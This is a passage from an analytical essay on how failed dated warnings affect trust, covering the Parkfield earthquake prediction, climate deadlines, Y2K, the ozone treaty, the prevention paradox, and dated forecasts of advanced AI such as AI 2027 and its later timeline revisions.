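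Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar surveyed three towns in the area at risk before the prediction's deadline (*Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, 1990). The state had mailed a brochure about the prediction to more than 122,000 households. In Coalinga, which had recently suffered a damaging earthquake, 94% of people had heard of the prediction. The figure was 86% in Paso Robles, which was about as close to Parkfield, and 65% in Taft, 75 miles away.

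About half the people in each town did something to prepare for the earthquake or limit the damage. Most chose easy steps, such as learning what to do during an earthquake or storing supplies, and only 7–17% bolted their house to its foundations. Residents also said they were in more danger before 1993 than afterwards. The date had helped them take the risk seriously, but it might also have encouraged them to relax too soon. Anyone in Parkfield who stopped preparing in 1993 would have been unready when the earthquake came in 2004.

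Coalinga residents prepared the most but had the lowest opinion of the forecast's effects. There, 43% reported some harm from it, such as damage to the local economy, compared with 27% in Taft. People can therefore resent a useful prediction even before its date has passed. Fewer than half the people in each town could accurately recall any given detail of the prediction, including its 95% probability. If people had forgotten the probability, they could not have used it to judge how badly the forecast had failed.

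Mileti and colleagues finished their research in 1990, so it does not show what happened to trust after 1993. In 1993 the US Geological Survey (USGS) called the experiment a "public policy success". In its 1994 review of the experiment, the USGS recommended funding research into how false alarms affect society, which suggests that officials did not think they knew.

That judgement rested partly on a second false alarm. In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake, officials warned seven counties of a roughly 40% chance that a magnitude 6 would follow within 72 hours. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from Parkfield that the chance was down to 15% by the second morning and that people there were joking about which side of the fault would fall into the sea. The warning expired at the end of the three days, and the USGS considered the episode a realistic fire drill. Publishing the falling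 odds let people see the warning expire gradually, although nobody can tell from this episode alone whether that protected trust.

### Deadlines for the climate

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The predicted disaster was an average of 22 years away in the 11 predictions made before 2000, and still 21 years away in the 68 made later. Rode and Fischbeck compare this pattern to crying wolf and warn that listeners may stop taking such forecasts seriously.

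Rode and Fischbeck's count should be read with care because it includes some statements that set a deadline for action. In 2009 Prince Charles said that the world had 96 months to avert irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse. The 96 months ended in 2017, but he had not said that the collapse would happen that year. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who like Charles appears in the count more than once, can more fairly be criticized, because he predicted that mass starvation would occur in the 1970s.

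Rode and Fischbeck also looked for predictions of catastrophe, so their collection is weak evidence about ordinary climate science. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Newspaper readers may not distinguish these projections from the failed predictions of catastrophe, but anyone deciding whether to believe climate scientists should.

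In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that such deadlines falsely imply a sudden threshold, when climate damage increases with each fraction of a degree. If the date passes without a visible catastrophe, the public may conclude that the warning was false. People who do believe the deadline may despair, or support drastic measures such as dimming sunlight because there seems to be no time for anything else.

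Supporters of deadlines reasonably reply that a government can't plan for "as soon as possible", and that a deadline of 2030 lets voters check whether it has kept its promise. The temperature limit is also tied to a date, since the world can emit only so much carbon before exceeding it. These arguments support the deadline as a policy target, but they do little to defend the slogan, which leaves out the temperature limit and implies that the planet will be lost if governments miss the deadline.

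None of this shows whether missed climate dates have reduced trust. Rode and Fischbeck counted predictions, and Asayama and colleagues reasoned about how people might respond. Both groups assume, as in the fable, that failed warnings reduce trust, which is the claim that most needs evidence. The earthquake studies provide only slightly better evidence. Turner and colleagues repeatedly measured confidence in scientists, and Major and Atwood measured how believable people found the news. Spence and colleagues worried about apathy but did not look for it, and the Parkfield survey was done too early to measure the effect of a missed date.

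Critics can use old failed predictions against new warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) runs from the fear in the 1930s that bombers would end civilisation, through Ehrlich's famines and nuclear winter, to warnings about AI. It treats them as signs of a recurring demand for stories of technological doom. The essay allows that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, but its long list encourages them not to. It also shows that a failed date may do little harm to a forecaster's credibility among sympathisers. Ehrlich's predicted collapse did not arrive in the 1970s, and he lost credibility with Palladium's author, but he evidently kept enough elsewhere to be a leading figure in the campaign about nuclear winter in the 1980s.

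### Believers after a failed prophecy

Followers may respond differently from onlookers. The classic account is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a woman living near Chicago, said beings from another planet had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences to watch what happened.

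No saucer came at midnight. According to the book, the group sat in distress until nearly five in the morning, when Martin received a message that their faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy and could not easily admit a mistake, and persuading others would make the belief feel more secure. He expected only deeply committed people with other believers around them to seek converts in this way, and the book reports that followers who waited alone were more likely to give up their belief.

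Thomas Kelly (2025) challenged nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using recently unsealed papers of Festinger's. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the flood was due. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. He also found that the researchers had shaped what they claimed to observe. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken, whom members regarded as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly concludes that the researchers knew their central claims were false.

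If Kelly is right, the best-known evidence that a failed prediction strengthens belief is worthless. His findings do not overturn the theory of cognitive dissonance, which many other experiments support, and they do not show that believers always leave. Many of William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, a large number lost faith, but others decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of them went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. A movement can therefore survive a failed date, but its survival depends on the minority who stay and is weak evidence of how the average believer reacted.

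Martin's case is even weaker evidence about people outside her group. Her neighbours had not given up anything for the flood, so they lost nothing by admitting that it had not come. A warning meant to change laws has to persuade people like them. If a forecaster's supporters remain loyal after the predicted date passes without disaster, that is poor evidence that the wider public will.

### How people judge a forecaster who was wrong

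Researchers can test onlookers' reactions more cleanly by inventing a forecaster and making the forecast fail. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) did something similar with witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Participants at first found a witness who was confident about everything more credible than one who admitted to being unsure of a detail. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about that detail, they found the unsure one more credible. The confident witness had made the same error but had also overestimated how much he or she knew.

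Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found the same penalty for advisers in *Cheap talk and credibility*. People rated confident but inaccurate advisers poorly. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they deserved to be. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded sure. Someone who makes a confident prediction could therefore gain an audience for years before its date and lose credibility only with those who eventually check, though a year in the prediction's title makes checking very easy.

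Forecasters can also protect their credibility by using numbers. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2018), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark showed people a forecast that an event was improbable and then told them that it had happened. Some saw the word "unlikely", some saw a figure such as 20% or a range, and others saw both words and figures. The forecaster lost the least credibility when the forecast was purely numerical, and a range worked as well as a single figure. Perhaps people take "unlikely" as a promise that the event won't happen, but understand that an event with a 20% chance will happen one time in five.

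That experiment concerned misses, whereas a predicted disaster that doesn't happen is a false alarm. Jenkins and Harris (2021) offer a way to connect the two in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*. They compared phrases that draw attention to an event happening, such as "there is a chance", with phrases that draw attention to it not happening, such as "it is doubtful". People found a forecaster less credible when the outcome went against the direction of the phrase, even if the probability was the same. Someone who warns of a disaster nearly always uses the first kind. "There is a real chance of catastrophe by 2030" and "catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely but possible" could both mean 20%, but if 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, the first will probably sound more mistaken.

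The most realistic of these experiments concerned projections of Covid-19 deaths, which researchers published early in the pandemic and soon had to revise. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans for *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could increase support for using them in policy, at least at first. Telling people that projections had been reversed reduced this gain and could leave trust in science lower than before. But emphasising uncertainty from the start also reduced trust in some cases. A forecaster who admits doubt may therefore lose some trust immediately to avoid the risk of losing more later, and politicians or campaigners who need support this year may not think that worthwhile.

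Criticism of the science also reduced trust more when it came from Democratic politicians than when it came from Republicans. Republicans were the more familiar critics of pandemic science at the time, so criticism from Democrats may have seemed more informative. If that explanation is right, a forecaster whose predicted date passes without disaster would lose more trust when former allies call the forecast a mistake than when longstanding opponents do.

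## The prevention paradox

A projection of deaths in an epidemic can turn out too high because the model was wrong, or because people saw the projection and stayed at home. The death toll may look the same either way. Many people use the term "prevention paradox" for the way a warning looks mistaken when people heed it and avert the harm. A forecaster whose warning worked deserves thanks rather than distrust, but a forecaster who was wrong also has every reason to claim that people averted the harm by heeding the warning.

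### Geoffrey Rose's paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different prevention paradox in 1981. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) explains that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each participant.

Suppose 10,000 people in a town each have a 5% chance of a heart attack over the next ten years, and the other 90,000 each have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will have about 500 heart attacks and the low-risk group about 900. If the whole town eats less salt and this cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, the town avoids 280 heart attacks, 180 of them in the low-risk group. But each low-risk person's chance falls only from 1% to 0.8%, so eating less salt prevents a heart attack for one in 500 of them.

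Real figures can be just as discouraging. Trust the Evidence's *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* cites an analysis in which 138 people had to take cholesterol-lowering statins for five years to prevent one death.

Nobody in the town can tell who the 280 people are. *The paradox of prevention* says that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". Researchers can still measure a drug's benefit by comparing thousands of people who took it with thousands who did not, but they can't make that kind of comparison for a single catastrophe that threatens everyone at once.

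### Prophecies that defeat themselves

The newer meaning, also known as the preparedness paradox, became common during the Covid-19 pandemic, but sociologists had described the process long before. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that collapses because customers hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. It is now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. If a government heard the same rumour and guaranteed every deposit, the bank might survive and the rumour would look baseless.

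Merton pointed out that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Predictions don't alter earthquakes or hurricanes either. An evacuation can save lives but can't stop a storm, so everyone can still see whether the storm came. AI is more like the bank, because people decide whether to build it and how fast. A warning could therefore change the event itself as well as the harm it does.

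The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be deeply unjust to mock them afterwards because things had turned out well. Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes his remark that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

Jonas wrote "may", and his argument needs that caution. It is a good reason to check whether anyone acted on a failed prophet's warning before laughing at the prophet, but it does not show that the prophet was right, and it does not defend one whom everybody ignored. It also applies better to some forecasters than to others. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so readers can fairly judge them on accuracy as well as on whether they did any good.

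### Dupuy's doomsayer

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has spent much of his career on Jonas's problem. He observes that doomsayers are ridiculed if the disaster doesn't come, and that if it does, nobody thanks them and some people blame them for it. He also thinks that people can know a disaster is coming without believing it, and that they won't act until they believe it.

Dupuy illustrates this with a parable by another philosopher, Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Noah got the carpenter's help by speaking as if the flood were certain, but the carpenter would have had no reason to come if he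 thought nothing could be done.

An ordinary preventive warning can be right even if the harm it describes never happens. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, gives the example of Bison Futé, the French traffic service, which forecasts jams so that drivers will change their plans. It describes what would happen if nobody changed anything, so its forecast can have been right even if the roads are clear. A prophet, by contrast, claims to describe what will actually happen, and so must choose a prediction that will still come true after people have heard it and reacted. Mathematicians call a value that reproduces itself in this way a fixed point.

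A simple example shows how accuracy can conflict with preventing a disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 90% if nobody is worried, and falls by eight percentage points for every ten points of probability that a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 90%, people take enough care to lower the real chance to 18%, and the announcement is badly wrong. Only an announcement of 50% is accurate, because it lowers the real chance to 50%. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore announce 50%, which leaves people in much more danger than an announcement of 90%.

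The forecaster could avoid the dilemma by saying that the chance is 90% if nobody acts and 18% if people take certain precautions, which is both accurate and alarming. Dupuy would doubt that people find a danger vivid enough to act on if they think they can avoid it, but he offers a parable rather than evidence. In the British game about seasonal forecasts, players offered more for protection as the stated probability rose, which suggests that people can respond to a risk without thinking it certain.

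Dupuy's solution is to announce a future in which people escape the disaster but it remains faintly visible, like a watermark. He does not think ordinary probabilities can describe such a future. His model is the Cold War, in which the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that people had simply been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected people by keeping them afraid. He thinks both accounts are correct, but if so, we cannot tell from the decades without a nuclear war how much was due to fear and how much to luck.

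Dupuy criticises people who announce a disaster as inevitable. Yves Cochet, a French politician, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that such fatalism discourages people from acting and so makes a collapse more likely. Cochet also couldn't use Jonas's defence if society is still standing in 2035, because he would have to claim that his warning prevented a collapse he had called certain.

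### The year 2000 problem

The best-known test of the prevention paradox is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, according to the Senate committee report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A program that took "00" to mean 1900 could miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. As the date approached, predictions ranged from billing errors to the end of civilisation.

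Governments and companies checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. Some expanded years to four digits, while others kept two and programmed computers to treat some of those numbers as years in the new century. They also replaced old equipment, and some turned their computers' clocks back to postpone the problem. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

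Some systems failed anyway. Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. A few American towns had trouble with their emergency telephone lines. None of this caused serious disruption. The full number of faults will probably never be known, because companies had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries told the international coordinating centre they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many.

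The committee judged that the spending had been necessary, given what experts knew in 1998 and early 1999. But its report shows that part of the danger had never existed. Experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and medical devices, to fail. After tests in late 1999, they lowered that estimate to 0.001%. Repairs are unlikely to explain the drop, because engineers could rarely fix such a chip without replacing the equipment around it.

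The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, points to countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians worked only on their most critical systems. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, but neither country had serious failures. American officials had also worried about small businesses, which seem mostly to have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them. Quiggin argues that nearly everyone should have done this, except where a failure would have been intolerable.

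One reply is that Italy did more than it seemed to. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that large Italian and Spanish companies treated Y2K as a global problem even though their governments said little about it publicly. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies had repaired their foreign branches, and that observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. If so, Italy's experience shows the result of doing less repair work rather than none.

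Defenders of the spending also say that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that if the standard account of the problem was right, places with older software should have suffered more. This is a fair objection to predictions of general collapse, although an old computer that runs one office may be easier to work around than a newer one connected to hundreds of others.

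Late starters could borrow tools and experience from the countries that had gone first, and Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and do the same. But not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools, and a country that depended heavily on computers would have taken a bigger risk by leaving the work until late.

Other countries may also have hidden their failures. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment could easily explain missing reports of billing errors, but no government could have hidden a national power cut.

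Quiggin's argument about timing is independent of the case of Italy. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers had to handle the new dates early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, but there were no reports of critical systems failing. Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

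The quiet of 1999 was strong evidence against a wave of critical Y2K failures, but only weak evidence against one or two. Suppose ten were on the way, each with an independent 35% chance of occurring in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be about 1%. With only two on the way, it would be 42%, so a cautious government could still reasonably have worried about one or two very bad failures.

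The repairs probably prevented many faults, since more than 70% of companies had reported Y2K glitches before the new year. There is much less reason to think they prevented the collapse of society, and a cheaper effort might have achieved most of the benefit. Barton, writing in the New Zealand Herald, reported that the research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, about a fifth of the $320 billion that IDC thought the world had spent. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, rejected the figure because IDC had based it on countries such as Russia and Vietnam. Farhad Manjoo, then technology columnist at Slate, was asked in WNYC Studios' *The Last Worst Time* whether the world had exaggerated the problem or solved it, and sensibly said it was a little of both.

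The public was less generous and evidently gave the repairs little credit. In a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers that Quiggin cites, 63% said Y2K had been mostly hype. He also looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003 and found that most referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment sales that Y2K had caused. Neither finding shows whether people became less willing to believe the next warning about computers.

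### The world without the ozone treaty

The ozone layer is a better example of prevention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end it. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that, since people had stopped talking about the ozone hole, it had never been worth worrying about.

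Scientists can answer him in a way that the Y2K repairers could not. They know the reactions by which chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and they have measured the gases in the air before and after the treaty. They can also model what the atmosphere would have been like without the treaty. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues did this, assuming that production of these gases would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

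The result depends on that growth rate, and companies might have cut back without a treaty once the damage became obvious. But researchers can check the chemistry in the model against the ozone loss that did occur. Nobody had a comparable model of how a few thousand computer faults would cause a society to collapse.

### When a forecaster can take the credit

Forecasters who say that their warning prevented a disaster should be able to explain how the disaster would have happened and name an action that was big enough, and early enough, to stop it. They also need evidence of what would have happened without that action, either from a place where people did not act or from a model that has passed other tests. Without these, the date could have passed without a disaster because of luck or because the forecast was wrong.

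The table applies these conditions to four claims. The last is the explanation that Dorothy Martin's group gave when its flood did not come.

| Claim | Known mechanism | Enough action | Comparison or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The treaty saved the ozone layer** | Yes | Yes | Models and measurements support it |
| **Repairs prevented many Y2K faults** | Yes | Yes | Glitches before 2000 support it |
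| **Repairs prevented social collapse** | Doubtful | Unclear | Countries that did less count against it |
| **Faith prevented the flood** | No | No | None |

A good claim of prevention can excuse most of a forecaster's failure, but it gives nobody a reason to trust the forecaster more, because sceptics also expected the date to pass quietly. Suppose a reader has 50% confidence in a forecaster who gave a 90% chance of disaster, and the rival is a sceptic who gave 1%. By the updating rule described earlier, that confidence falls to 9% if the date passes quietly. If people take precautions that the forecaster had said would cut the chance of disaster to 18%, confidence should fall only to 45%.

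Half-hearted precautions excuse much less. If they would have cut the chance only from 90% to 80%, confidence should fall to 17%.

A place where nobody took precautions is far more informative. If the forecaster gave a 90% chance of disaster there and disaster happens, confidence in the forecaster should rise from 50% to 99%. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster can't credit precautions. That is why the argument about Y2K keeps returning to Italy, since both sides expected a quiet new year in the United States after $100 billion of repairs.

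Without such a comparison, a forecaster can claim to have been right whatever happens. Investment Executive's *The Y2K bug* complained that the doomsayers would have said "I told you so" if the world had melted down, and could take the credit because it hadn't. Quiggin describes the same problem inside organisations. A manager who recommended expensive repairs could always say they had worked, while one who recommended waiting risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. Even honest managers therefore had good reason to spend too much.

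Forecasters can guard against wrongly crediting their warnings with preventing a catastrophe by saying in advance what action would be enough and by when. If nobody takes that action and the date passes without a catastrophe, they were wrong or lucky, and they can't decide afterwards that some smaller step prevented it. They also can't complain before the date that everyone is ignoring them and later claim that their warning was heeded.

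For forecasts of AGI, the action would have to have slowed its development. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese companies, but they would not explain a delay at the leading American ones.

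Lifland and colleagues made their forecast for 2027 in November 2026, so they evidently did not think anything done by then had ruled out that date. If the forecast events do not happen in 2027 and there has been no substantial deliberate slowdown, their warnings will not be the reason. If governments or companies do slow down, the team would still have to show that the delay was long enough to matter, for example by estimating how much computing power the companies left unused and how much progress it would have produced.

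AGI could also arrive when predicted and do no great harm. People who had warned of a catastrophe might then say that safety research had prevented it. To support that claim, they would need to show what the research had changed, perhaps through tests in which similar systems trained without its methods behaved dangerously.

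## Warnings that named a year for advanced AI, and how they have fared

Forecasters can be right about when AI will become powerful and wrong about whether it will do harm, or the other way round. Critics often fail to separate the two when they list failed predictions about AI. Most of the older failed predictions were about what machines would be able to do, and the people who made them were usually looking forward to it. Predictions that AI would cause disaster by a particular year are mostly recent, and few of their dates have passed.

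### Early forecasts of human-level machines

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. All three appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts about AI.

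Simon and Minsky expressed no doubt, so their predictions failed. Good claimed only a probability above 50%. If he meant 60%, someone who started out equally confident in Good and in a sceptic who gave 1% should have ended the century with about 29% confidence in Good, which is a serious loss of trust but well short of a refutation.

Simon also predicted in 1958, with his colleague Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late. Like the Parkfield forecasters, they were right about the event but badly wrong about the date, though it would have been a bigger mistake to conclude in 1968 that computers would never play championship chess.

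None of these forecasts described a catastrophe. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge came closer in 1993, when he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Archive counts this as a failure because 2023 has passed. But in the same essay Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his outer limit is still four years away.

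Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, but he began as an enthusiast. In 2001 he guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel cited this and other early predictions in an essay arguing that people defer too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky had hoped his own small team would build the AI, and that in about 1999, when Yudkowsky was around 20, he expected powerful nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity.

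Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction was a dated warning of catastrophe, and it failed. Garfinkel's critics replied that Yudkowsky had long since abandoned what he believed at that age. This is a good defence of his later argument that AI will be hard to control, which does not depend on his old dates, but a weaker defence of his confidence. Someone who can't assess the argument and is deciding how much to trust him can reasonably count the old failures against him.

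Collections of failed predictions also need checking. The Archive lists a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky as predicting that the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would come in 2021. But the passage it quotes contains no year and only imagines how quickly computing speeds would double once AIs had reached human level. The Archive also includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that one of Facebook's *goals* for the next five to ten years was to surpass people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The same year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said AI could probably automate, "either now or in the near future", most mental tasks that take a person one second, and the Archive gave him a deadline of 2021.

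Some of the most able people in the field made predictions that were decades too early, which is a good reason to discount an expert's confidence about a date. That applies to confident sceptics too, since they have to predict the same technology. But a collection of incorrect predictions can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out the ones who were right.

### GPT-5 and the White House

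When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the events it described, though their median estimates were later. Four months later, more than a year before 2027 began, two White House advisers declared that views like theirs had failed.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap, but it was a modest improvement on OpenAI's previous best model. Two days later, David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models were scoring about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were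 starting to specialise. He added that AI still could not set its own objectives.

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted Sacks's whole statement. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the post, was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian. Sacks had acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less cautious, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

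Sacks had good evidence that no one company was running away with the technology in 2025, but *AI 2027* had not predicted that one would be. It placed the rapid loop from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. For the middle of 2025 it described AI agents that were impressive in theory, unreliable in practice and not yet widely used, which was close to what happened. The forecast had fallen behind schedule in some respects, but it was much too early to call it disproved.

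In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited as Zvi, 2025) compared Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing, and announced in 1911 that the danger had been imaginary. The comparison shows why an early quiet period proves little, but even a forecaster who was wrong could use it. It stops being a defence when the stated date arrives. Zvi also conceded that Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year.

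Much of the reaction to GPT-5 seems to have been to its name. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought the model roughly matched the existing trend. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger step. It predicted that policymakers would now believe that AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. If so, AI forecasters lost credibility because a product disappointed people, although none of their dates had passed.

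One prominent forecast failed in 2025. In March, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, Zvi estimated that the figure was about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies used. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant code at Anthropic, where 90% was more plausible. Zvi had bet against the forecast at the time. Its failure made him trust Anthropic's projections less, mainly those about how fast people adopt AI, and to a lesser extent the company's claims about AI's abilities.

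Anthropic did not back away from its forecast, and at the end of August 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark still thought that companies could build a very powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Zvi and his readers disagreed about when such forecasts expire. He took "AGI by 2027" to mean before 2027 begins, while one commenter reported getting the answer "before 2027 ends" from three leading chatbots. For a forecast made in 2025, that one-year difference is nearly half the time until the later deadline.

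### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, but that figure averages very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

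The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered this a worse measure. They had also forecast how long a programming task AI could handle, and progress almost exactly matched the pace of the curve they had intended to publish. The curve they did publish contained an error, and progress was only 66% as fast as it showed. They reported both numbers, but the published curve is the fairer one to grade because it was the only one readers had in April 2025.

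At 65% of the pace, the progress that the scenario expected in the roughly 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, until December 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario expected by the end of 2027, would arrive around the middle of 2029. At the revised pace of 75%, the two dates become roughly August 2027 and December 2028. In February the authors thought even the 65% dates were too early, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for this, they expected the progression from automated programming to superintelligence to take place between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

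All these measures concern ability, money or computing power. A good score on them is evidence that the authors understand how fast AI is moving, but hardly any evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people.

### Two years earlier in seven months

The authors also publish their median forecasts for a milestone they call the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

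| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2026** | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| **April 2026** | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| **August 2026** | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to new measurements from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest programming tasks that AI can do reliably, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the length he considered necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about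 six months earlier.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a second method, in use by August, that starts from how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that they were working twice as fast, that the gain in speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

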